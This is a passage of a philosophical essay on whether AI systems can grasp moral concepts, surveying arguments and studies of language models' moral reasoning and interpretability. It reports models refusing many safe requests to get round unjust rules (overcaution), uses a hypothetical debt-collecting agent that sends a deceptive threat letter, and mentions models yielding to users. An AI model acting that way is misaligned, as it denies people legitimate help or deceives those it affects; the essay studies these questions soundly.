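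The dentist has presumably had toothache herself, so her case does not show that someone could manage with the third-person concept alone. People born unable to feel physical pain come closer to showing this. They have to learn from others that burns hurt, but nobody thinks this would excuse them for burning someone. Their case shows that a person can have duties about a kind of suffering without having felt it. It does not show what a being that had never felt anything could grasp, because these people can still be lonely or frightened.

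### Rodogno and the colour red

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that knowing every fact about pain would not give a being the concept of moral wrongness. He defends a form of sentimentalism, the view that moral judgements depend on emotions. On this view, judging that the debt letter was wrong roughly means judging that it merits emotions such as guilt in the sender and anger in the customer. Semler quotes him as saying that to use "morally wrong" correctly we must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". A being that had never felt guilt or anger could learn when people feel them, but it would not grasp what makes them appropriate.

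Rodogno compares it to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She can say which things are red and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours seem cheerful or calming, because that depends on what the colours look like. *The heart of an AI* similarly claims that present systems may make moral choices but have no moral sense, because they lack emotions such as sympathy.

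Semler gives three replies. First, someone can miss some inferences about red and still have the concept. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue over whether she learns something when she first sees red, but they assume she could already think about red. Second, the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and can work out that red might suggest anger because blood and fire are red. Third, we should not assume that a being without moral emotions would misuse "morally wrong", since a zombie would use it exactly as we do.

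The example of Mary is effective against the claim that the blind woman has no concept of red. The zombie example is less useful. Rodogno could agree that the zombie says "wrong" at the right moments but deny that it means what we mean by the word, because it has only the outward signs of the emotions the word is about.

The dispute depends on whether wrongness is like being funny. Someone with no sense of humour could learn which jokes make people laugh, but he could tell whether a new kind of joke was funny only by watching an audience. If wrongness were like that, an unfeeling AI agent would always have to defer to beings with feelings, and its "wrong" would mean something like "what upsets them". But we can usually give reasons why an act is wrong in a way that we cannot for a joke. The debt letter was wrong because it deceived the customer to get his money, and a being that understood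 deception could apply the same reasoning to a new kind of fraud. Rodogno can reply that the reasoning has to start somewhere, and that people came to object to deception because they resented it. That may well be how humans acquired the concept, but Semler answers such developmental arguments by saying that another being might acquire it differently, from examples or definitions.

One could also try to give a machine the emotions, or at least states that function like them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that makes a robot revise its representations after a mistake to avoid repeating it. This captures part of what guilt does, but a spellchecker that learns from its errors also has a state of this kind. To count as guilt, the state would have to be a response to having done wrong, not merely to having failed, so the robot would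 already need some concept of wrongness.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's two doctoral supervisors, thinks an unfeeling being could not be a moral agent (*Moral zombies*, 2021). Véliz imagines creatures that give to charity, keep promises, and insult and betray people just as we do, but have no experiences. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such creatures, but argues that it is incoherent to regard them as moral agents. Algorithms are something like these creatures, since they affect people's lives and feel nothing.

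Véliz argues that acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and that only a being that can feel can value anything. An unfeeling system's "values" would just be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for how much weight each should get. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it steps back. If it has never felt pain, Véliz says, it is unclear whether it is responding to the reason she gave. People can respond to that reason because they have an "internal moral lab", in which they imagine the effects of what they might do, remember what it is like to be hurt, and flinch.

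According to Véliz, we can sympathise with pain we have never felt as long as we know what some pain is like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that this limited experience gives us less understanding than it seems to. Mel has been sad, but a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed to understand depression on that basis. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine being one.

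These cases show that a little experience is not enough for understanding, but Véliz claims only that some experience is necessary. We care about the octopus partly because we think its suffering, like ours, is bad for the one who suffers while it lasts. Semler acknowledges that nearly everyone in these examples is conscious and that the claim about entirely unfeeling agents is somewhat speculative. He then asks defenders of the requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help with the rest of morality.

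Véliz has a plausible answer to the first question. A being that has never felt anything can know that pain is bad only because someone told it, which is how most people know that a certain mushroom is poisonous. Bernáth makes a similar point about a robot that follows the rules for looking after people without knowing why following them is good. Yet a person can break a rule without knowing why it is good. A colour-blind driver who tells traffic lights apart by their position can still run a red light. So Véliz and Bernáth may have found something missing from an unfeeling being's moral understanding without showing that the being could not act wrongly. Semler requires moral understanding for responsibility, so such a being might act wrongly without being responsible. Véliz would reject this possibility, because Véliz takes being a moral agent to mean being responsible for one's moral actions.

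Some of Véliz's claims about algorithms concern how they worked rather than what they felt. Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, and that a program told not to make people cry would get vaccination wrong, because vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. This fairly described much of the software that sorted job applicants in 2021. A language model can account for this exception when someone explains it, and usually does so without the explanation. Others argue that machines cannot be moral because no set of rules captures morality. Semler answers that this is a problem with programming, not with a lack of consciousness.

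Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone. It can say why it did so and why that was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim, but it does not know what being hurt feels like. Semler sees no reason to excuse it. Many philosophers think that zombies are impossible because anything that worked exactly as we do would be conscious. Semler's conclusion could still hold if they are right, since an AI system might have the capacities for moral agency without working exactly as we do.

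### What feelings do for human beings

Véliz also uses the example of psychopaths, who can be very intelligent but lack remorse and, in Véliz's view, cannot appreciate morality. Véliz cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. But Semler notes that psychopaths also govern themselves badly in ways that have little to do with emotion, and the study by Aharoni and colleagues undermined the evidence that psychopaths lack moral concepts. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so their example cannot show what a being without any feelings could grasp.

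The evidence fits better with the claim that feelings help people use moral concepts they already have. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim, for example, made up for his mistaken view of what was wrong. Bernáth points out that people often revise the morality they grew up with because of what they experienced. Feelings can also mislead. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not feel fear or frustration.

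So an unfeeling agent might need some other safeguard against moral error, and there may be jobs it should not have even if it reasons well. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that we should sometimes prefer a human decision-maker to an artificial moral agent without consciousness, particularly where relationships and some forms of responsibility matter. For example, a bereaved family might reasonably want to hear bad news from someone who can grieve. Their preference is a reason to give the task to a human, but it does not show that a machine is incapable of acting wrongly.

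### Judging an act wrong without caring

Even if moral concepts do not require feeling, they may require motivation. Someone who says that lying is wrong but has never been at all reluctant to lie seems not to mean it. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it, although a stronger motive, such as greed, can outweigh this one. Externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are linked in this way. Zangwill, for instance, holds that whether a person cares about doing wrong depends on what else they want.

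The usual objection to internalism appeals to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. The psychopath whose assaults Semler counts as wrong is such a person.

R. M. Hare's answer was that amoralists use moral words in "inverted commas", so that when they say lying is wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. This is probably true of some people, but not of every possible amoralist. A man in a town of contented meat-eaters could be persuaded by argument that eating meat is wrong, defend that view against all his neighbours, and then order a steak without a qualm. He can't be reporting what other people call wrong, because they disagree with him.

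Michael Smith defended internalism by comparing moral words to colour words. In his example, a woman blind from birth can apply colour words as reliably as sighted people because a machine responds to the surfaces around her. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the words, and others that nobody can master them without the right visual experiences. Her reliability cannot settle the dispute, because both sides accept it and disagree about whether it is enough for mastery. Similarly, Smith argued, an externalist cannot refute internalism just by describing an amoralist who uses "wrong" reliably.

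Rodogno's blind woman is very similar, but he uses her to argue for a link with emotion, while Michael Smith was defending a link with motivation. In both cases the comparison favors neither side, since internalists cannot simply assume that reliability is not enough. Michael Smith therefore added another argument. Suppose I plan to vote for one party and you convince me that it would be right to vote for the other. If I am a good and strong-willed person, I will now want to vote for the other one. Externalists have to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Michael Smith thought such a desire would be a kind of fetish, since good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare. But a general desire to do right seems harmless, and even useful to someone who has just discovered she was mistaken about what matters. *Motivação moral* (2022), a Portuguese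 reference article, examines Michael Smith's case for internalism and then several reasons to accept externalism.

Michael Smith's version of internalism allows exceptions for failures of practical rationality. For example, a severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother but feel no motivation to go. This version is more believable than the strict one, but the man with the steak is still a problem for it, because nothing else about him seems irrational.

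None of these views requires the motive to be felt. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that belief alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and infers that moral motivation requires feeling. But most philosophers who accept Hume's point today take it to be about desire, and Thea's desire for a marker moves her without any particular feeling. Semler argues that an unfeeling agent could also want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. But it is not guaranteed to have either kind, and an AI agent would have to get them from its training and instructions.

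Suppose the debt-collecting agent calls the false threat a lie and says that lying is wrong, but shows no tendency to avoid lying. One false threat would not be enough to show this, because the agent's goal of getting paid might have outweighed a real reluctance to lie. A fairer test would be to let it choose, across many cases, between the threat and an honest reminder that was just as likely to get the debt paid. If it chose the threat as often as the reminder, its judgement that lying is wrong would have no influence on what it did.

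A strict internalist would conclude that the agent had not really judged the threat to be wrong. If it never made such judgements, it might have no moral concepts at all, and its letter would be no more wrong than a lion's kill. This result is uncomfortable because a system could then escape moral judgement by being completely indifferent to morality. An externalist would say that the agent knew the letter was wrong and sent it anyway. Semler's verdict on the psychopath implies the same, provided the agent also meets the other conditions for acting wrongly.

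On Michael Smith's version, either the agent does not make moral judgements or it is practically irrational. How it uses the word "wrong" elsewhere can help to decide between these. If it advises a colleague not to send such a letter, objects when a supplier lies to the firm, and says that the customer deserves an apology, it treats wrongness as a reason against an act in everything but its own conduct. We would call a person like that a hypocrite, and hypocrites have moral concepts. If it only labels letters "wrong" when asked to sort them, and the label never affects anything else it says or does, there is much less reason to think that it has judged anything to be wrong.

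## What answers to moral cases show about a language model's concepts

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked nearly 300 American adults to compare explanations of why ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, were or were not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one explanation and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. The researchers did not at first mention that a computer was involved. People rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy it seemed.

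This is some evidence that GPT-4 could sort familiar cases and give suitable reasons for its verdicts. But people have condemned robbery in print so often that a system might write a good paragraph about it just by recombining what they said.

### Good answers and good reasons

Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, addressed this problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026).

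According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Haas and colleagues start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know of their language (competence) and how they use it on a particular occasion (performance). Linguists can use this distinction to excuse mistakes, since a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, but Haas and colleagues use their version mainly to question successes. Competence is usually the best explanation of good performance in people, whereas a language model might perform well because the answers were in its training data.

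Competence in this sense requires more than having moral concepts. A flatterer who calls an act wrong whenever his listener seems to disapprove of it knows what "wrong" means, but his verdicts do not depend on what makes acts wrong. So a model that passes a good test of competence probably has the concepts it used, but a model that fails may have them without using them.

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be imitating moral reasoning from its training data, which probably includes most of the tests that psychologists and philosophers have devised for people, along with commentary on the answers. The second is that many considerations can bear on a case and change one another's importance. In May's example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise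 party, and whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The third is that moral outlooks vary between cultures and areas of life, and a model can answer from several incompatible outlooks without holding any of them.

### A test worked through

Haas and colleagues propose dealing with imitation through adversarial tests, which use new cases where the obvious answer is wrong. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a confusing family tree. In a similar case, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a baby. The son will raise a child who is genetically his half-sibling. Much of the writing that mentions fathers, sons' wives and babies together is about incest, but here no relatives have sex and the biological parents are not related to each other. A model that condemned the plan as incest would be responding to the resemblance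 rather than to what matters, such as whether the son felt pressured or what the family would tell the child.

Such a case may not be a useful test for long, because later models may train on it once researchers publish it. Some people would also call the plan incest at first, and we would say they had judged too quickly, not that they didn't know what incest was.

Confirmatory tests are designed to find evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. An experimenter could describe the debt letter to the model, ask how wrong it was on a scale from 0 to 10, and then change one detail at a time.

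| Change to the case | What should happen to the rating | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The letter goes out on a Tuesday, not a Monday | It stays the same | The rating depends on incidental wording |
| The letter is very courteous | It hardly changes | The model is judging rudeness |
| The customer asked for mock threats to train his staff | It falls sharply | The model condemns any mention of a false threat |
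| He asked for mock threats, but this one goes to his mother, who knows nothing about it | It rises again | The model treats consent as an excuse without asking whose consent it was |

The last row matters most because the customer's request excuses the letter only if the recipient knows about it. A model could learn separately that consent excuses an act and that deceiving the elderly is bad, but it has to combine these facts to treat this consent as irrelevant. Correct answers also become harder to explain by memorization as cases gain details. Ten details with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a case, and nobody has written about most of them.

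The experimenter should also vary how the question is asked. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

### Moral details that nobody points out

Most tests describe cases in moral language, which makes them easier for the model. If a story says that an agent "lied" to a customer, the model does not have to identify the lie itself. It is harder to notice the lie in a long log that records a search for court cases that found none, a discussion of fonts, and an email saying that proceedings have begun. The model then has to apply a moral concept to a case that nobody has described in moral words.

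In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared performance on the two kinds of case. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published stories. They had to list the morally relevant features, give each a weight, explain why it mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being asked for their own verdicts. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at picking out the relevant features.

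The second experiment used 12 stories based on unpublished narratives. Kilov and colleagues removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant detail. This time three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, were significantly worse than people at finding those features, while the other three, including GPT-4o, were not. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion.

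The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues gave each system a score β from which one can calculate how often assessors would prefer its response to the human one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o's β of 0.33 for finding relevant features means that assessors would prefer its response about 58% of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β of −0.35 means they would prefer its response about 41% of the time.

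The human standard was also higher than "ordinary people" suggests. For each story, the researchers collected four to six human responses and entered the best one, but they used the first response from each model. The models were therefore losing to something like the best of five people. This selection does not explain why some models did worse in the second experiment, because the researchers chose human responses the same way in both. Kilov and colleagues added responses from university philosophers to the second experiment, and the philosophers did no better than the other humans on any task. Either philosophers are no more perceptive about everyday life than other people, or the assessors could not detect the difference.

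A person who overlooks a lie in a long log has been inattentive. To test whether she has the concept of lying, we would point to the relevant line and ask what she thinks of it. The models did roughly as well as people once they had features to reason about. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some models from early 2025 applied their moral concepts inconsistently than that they lacked moral concepts.

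### A thousand dilemmas and what to say about them

*MoReBench* (2025), a much larger test by Chiu and colleagues, uses 1,000 dilemmas to score a model mainly on how it reasons rather than on which side it takes. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

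Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the answer identifies someone the decision affects, explains how two considerations interact, or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. Another language model marks which criteria an answer meets. An answer that met all the desirable criteria and none of the harmful ones would score 100.

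Chiu and colleagues concluded that moral reasoning in leading models was lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute the first conclusion. They point out that the philosophers' task was to list everything a good answer should consider, while the models had to write an answer, which would be tedious if it mentioned everything.

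Zhu and Lazar therefore also asked models to write lists of criteria. They used the same automatic judge to measure how much of each philosopher's list the model's list covered, giving more weight to important criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the two tasks gave very different results.

| Model | Score of the model's ordinary answer | Share of the human list covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
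| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

Models also listed considerations that the philosophers had left out. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the lists from 11 models and 2,542 that appeared only in the human lists.

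The wording of the human criteria accounts for more of the gap. Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria general enough to suit different good answers, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. For example, an answer can discuss the friend's feelings about the meal sensibly and still fail a criterion that requires one particular remark about those feelings. Rewriting the overly specific criteria to make them general enough raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

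One of Chiu and colleagues' checks supports this diagnosis. Experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged only 0.53 for one group and 0.55 for another, where 1 is perfect. If good human answers leave out much of what is on the lists, a model's omissions cannot show that it lacks the concepts.

Zhu and Lazar's own result may be too generous to the models, however, because a list that mentions honesty, autonomy, consequences and everyone affected will partly match the expert list for almost any dilemma. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered slightly more of the human lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers were far worse. This may be because even small models know a great deal about morality but organise it badly, as Zhu and Lazar think, or because Mistral's lists were generic. One could measure how much of the match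 is generic by scoring a model's list about the unappealing meal against the philosopher's list about the scarce medicine. Only coverage beyond that level would show that the model had applied its concepts to the case.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, raise a related objection to the original test, that mentioning a consideration is different from using it. Someone can list "the customer's right not to be deceived" among the things that matter and then ignore it when reaching a conclusion. Chiu and colleagues include criteria about how considerations interact, but Kierans and colleagues doubt that a checklist without a worked-out account of moral theories can show whether a model applied a principle correctly. They also object that one version of the score, which penalises length, rewards short answers that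 meet the criteria without revealing any reasoning.

So the disagreement is largely about what the models had to do. Chiu and colleagues measured how complete and well organised a model's answer was, while Zhu and Lazar measured how many relevant considerations it could produce when asked. Producing considerations shows that a model can connect a case with moral ideas, and explaining how they interact shows that it can draw inferences from those ideas. Neither study answers the challenge from Kilov and colleagues, because ending a dilemma by asking what someone should do already indicates that something is morally at stake.

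Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. May does not believe that any current system is morally competent. Both could be right, since Lazar's claim is about how good the reasoning is and May's is about what produces it. They would disagree if Lazar took good reasoning about new cases as strong evidence that moral considerations produced it, which is a reasonable view.

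### Ranking one wrong against another

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more basic kind of order in models' judgements. If a model weighs wrongs against one another, its verdicts should be transitive. Suppose they rank hitting someone as at least as wrong as betraying a team, and betraying a team as at least as wrong as desecrating a shrine. They should then rank hitting someone as at least as wrong as desecrating a shrine. If they instead ranked the desecration as worse, no assignment of degrees of wrongness could fit them all.

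Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. The wrongs fell into seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. Each model was tested on six groups of descriptions, ranging from severe to mild, with each pair presented in both orders. This produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. Because a model's answer can vary from run to run, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option.

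In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the looser standard and 6 the stricter one. Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might draw on several coherent outlooks, as people in different cultures do, and so switch between rankings. Switching would suit a system with many kinds of users, but only 13 sets fitted this explanation.

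Reversing the order of the options disrupted the answers more. It changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of descriptions, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging can hide circular preferences. Suppose that in one set a model judges hitting worse than betrayal with a probability of 0.9, betrayal worse than desecration with 0.9, and desecration worse than hitting with 0.6. In another set the circle runs the other way, and the model judges betrayal worse than hitting with a probability of 0.6, desecration worse than betrayal with 0.6, and hitting worse than desecration with 0.9. Averaged over the two sets, the model judges hitting worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than desecration, and hitting worse than desecration, each with a probability of 0.65, which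 is a consistent ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the models' actual choices, four of the five models appeared to share much the same moral hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom.

These results are better evidence about whether a model applies its moral concepts consistently than about whether it has them. Someone can know that betrayal and desecration are both wrong without having a settled view about which is worse, and if pressed, she may choose whichever she read first. Wasson and colleagues note that earlier research found people's moral judgements to be transitive, though people also change their verdicts depending on how cases are framed and ordered. The models also had to answer at once, with their reasoning switched off, so it is fairer to compare their answers with people's snap judgements. Models that can reason first sometimes reach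 different conclusions.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes judging a model's competence by the structure of its answers before deciding which values it should have. This lets researchers assess competence without settling whether betrayal is worse than desecration. But structure alone has nothing to do with morality, since a program that ranked wrongs by the number of letters in their descriptions would produce perfectly transitive rankings.

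### Rewording and distraction

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to a prompt, such as how the options are labelled, can change a model's apparent moral preferences. It used the Moral Machine scenarios, in which a driverless car has to hit one group of people or another. Part of the problem with Llama 2 7B, a small model, was that it could not reliably follow the instructions. We can't learn anything about its concept of wrongness from mistakes of that kind. Larger models seemed to understand the format, and the study attributes their failures to how they represented the values or reasoned about combinations of them.

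Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that incidental emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous. Models might be excused for having no firm view on driverless-car dilemmas, which are hard, but that excuse does not apply to these cases. If a sad remark about the weather makes a model more lenient about the debt letter, its verdict depends partly on something irrelevant to the letter.

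Whether this is evidence against having the concept depends on how much the rating changes when the relevant facts change. Suppose a distraction moves a model's rating of the letter by 3 points out of 10, while learning that the customer had asked for mock threats moves it by 8. The model is distractible but is mainly judging the deception. If both changes moved the rating by 3 points, we would have little reason to think deception played a special part. A study that varies only irrelevant details cannot distinguish between these two cases.

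Kelly and colleagues found that the best models of late 2026 seldom change their answers to simple questions when the wording changes, so results from the older Llama 2 are a poor guide to them. But this consistency may not extend to moral questions, because unlike most simple questions, they often have no single correct answer that a model can check.

### Allowed but wrong, forbidden but right

Semler's minimum for having moral concepts was the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. No published study appears to ask current models Turiel's question, whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Aharoni and colleagues used both moral and conventional transgressions and remarked that computers might not distinguish them as people do. But they had people rate GPT-4's explanations and did not test whether GPT-4 drew the distinction.

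*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides the closest substitute. It tested 14 small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on short phrases that people had classified as matters of morality, prudence, aesthetics, etiquette or evidence. Comforting or mocking a crying child was classified as a moral matter, and interrupting a speaker as a matter of etiquette. After five examples, each model had to complete the words "is a matter of". Between 81% and 92% of the time, the models favoured the word for the category people had chosen over the words for the other four, compared with about 20% for guessing.

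Even small models can therefore sort familiar conduct into moral and other kinds. But a memorised list could produce the same result, as with Semler's imagined chatbot. To show more than that, the models would also have to classify mocking the child as wrong even in a school that encourages it, and interrupting as fine in a family where everyone does it. This would be easy to test. Turiel's own examples are surely in the models' training data, so the experimenter would need unfamiliar acts and invented authorities.

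*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that do not deserve obedience because they are unjust or absurd, come from an illegitimate authority, or have a justified exception. Across 19,430 responses, models gave usable help 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% when there was nothing wrong with the rule. They helped most often, in 32.9% of cases, when the rule came from an illegitimate authority. Models still refused 59.6% of the requests that a separate check had classed as safe, so danger does not explain those refusals.

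The gap between 24.6% and 4.2% is evidence that the models can separate "forbidden" from "wrong" to some extent. The low rate of help is much weaker evidence that they usually cannot, because a person can recognise that a rule is unjust and still refuse to break it. Lazar, whose group carried out the study, suggests that training models to obey rules themselves has made them too ready to enforce other people's. To find out whether a model has the concept of an unjust rule, researchers should ask it whether the rule is fair, separately from asking for help.

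### Where people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on real dilemmas with those of many people. The models agreed with people when people agreed with one another, but did not reflect the range of views when people were divided, and relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

That may be a serious fault in an adviser with millions of users, but it is not a sign of missing concepts, because no single person reflects the range of human opinion either. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian would each give a narrow set of reasons about euthanasia, yet both understand the moral concepts they are using. Kierans and colleagues point out that predicting how a population will judge a case is a different task from deriving a judgement from principles, and a system could be good at one and bad at the other. A pollster who forecast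 a town's moral opinions perfectly would have shown only that he understood the people who live there. Whether a model agrees with the majority is therefore weaker evidence about whether it has moral concepts than it seems.

### Lacking a concept or applying it unevenly

A manager who handles complaints might make roughly the errors that the experiments found in language models. She might overlook the one unfair detail in a long email, judge two grievances differently depending on which she reads first, be harsher after a sad phone call, and refuse to bend a rule she would admit is absurd. We might want someone else to do her job, but we would not say that she doesn't know what unfairness is.

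A sceptic can object that the comparison begs the question. We treat the manager's errors as lapses because we already have good evidence that she has the concept, including a lifetime of resenting unfairness and apologising for it. Whether a language model has the concept is still in doubt, and its successes might come from imitation. An error that is only a lapse in the manager could therefore show that the model lacks the concept.

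This is right about familiar cases, but imitation explains a model's successes less well the newer the case is. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the stories had never been published, and half the models found the relevant features about as well as the best of several people. The sceptic also has to explain what the model is tracking if not wrongness. The agent that condemned only rude letters seemed to be tracking rudeness, since all its errors pointed to it. The errors in these experiments point to several different influences, namely the order of the options, the labels, the emotional tone and the format. That looks more like interference with a judgement than like a different concept, though a model whose verdicts were mostly the result of interference would not be making a judgement at all.

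None of these experiments shows whether a model can correct its own use of a concept, which would help to separate the two explanations. An experimenter could show a model its two conflicting rankings of hitting and desecration and ask it to resolve the conflict. Models often give way to whoever is talking to them, so agreeing that the rankings conflict is not enough. The experimenter should also defend each ranking in turn, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes with a bad one of the same length and confidence. A model that has the concept but applies it unevenly should tend to favour the better argument, even when that means refusing to change its mind.

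## How moral concepts are represented inside language models

A model that calls the debt letter a lie may be judging it or only repeating what people say about such letters. Researchers can look for the difference inside the network because they can record and change any number it computes. By late 2026 several groups had done this with moral judgements, though only in open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, not in the strongest current systems.

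### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, with 2,048 numbers per list in one of the smaller models. A single number is rarely interpretable by itself because it usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list, which I will call the network's activity.

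A probe, such as the one that recovered the Othello board, is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To look for dishonesty, researchers might record this activity as the model reads letters containing either false threats or polite reminders, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also sorts new letters correctly, the activity contains information about the difference.

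A concept direction is a line through the activity along which some property varies. The easiest way to find one is to subtract the average activity for one kind of text from the average for the other. Suppose a toy network has only three numbers, which average (3, 1, 2) for false threats and (1, 0, 0) for reminders. The difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, so dividing by 3 gives a direction of length one: v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). To see how far along this line a new letter lies, we project its activity h onto v:

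s = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃

A letter with activity (4, 1, 1) scores 8/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 ≈ 3.7, and one with activity (1, 1, 0) scores 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the first looks more like a false threat.

Steering changes the activity to see how the output changes. The usual method adds α times a direction v to the activity h, giving h + αv. If α is 3, the activity (4, 1, 1) becomes (6, 2, 3) and its score rises by 3. If the model then describes an honest reminder as deceitful, the direction has some influence on what the model says.

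A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions in a language model's activations without labeled examples. It learns to rebuild each activation, which is a list of numbers, by adding together a few "features" from a large set, in one case 64 out of about 131,000. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to identify what they have in common.

### Five moral concerns in fourteen models

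In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods except the trained probe. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each concern, such as a teenager laughing at someone fumbling with their groceries. GPT-5-mini wrote most of these, modelled on published ones, and human experts checked them. About 200 more scenarios described breaches of mere social convention.

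The researchers ran the scenarios through 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half the models were trained only to predict text, and the rest were also trained to follow instructions. The researchers computed a direction for each concern at every layer by comparing its scenarios with those about breaches of convention. They then projected Reddit posts onto these directions without using the labels that human raters had given the posts.

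In all seven text-prediction models, posts about a concern tended to score higher on its direction than baseline posts. The models had therefore learned something about these concerns from ordinary text, before anyone trained them to behave well. But the scores overlapped heavily. In a typical model, a post about authority would score higher than a baseline post on the authority direction about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was about 56%, and chance would give 50%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

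The evidence so far is correlational, but Yu and colleagues intervened by steering models while they filled in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, they found a layer where pushing the model's activations along a direction raised the matching score in proportion to the push. Steering lowered scores on a standard general-knowledge exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the models they checked. The effects on moral scores were modest. In the instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the strongest push raised a score by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

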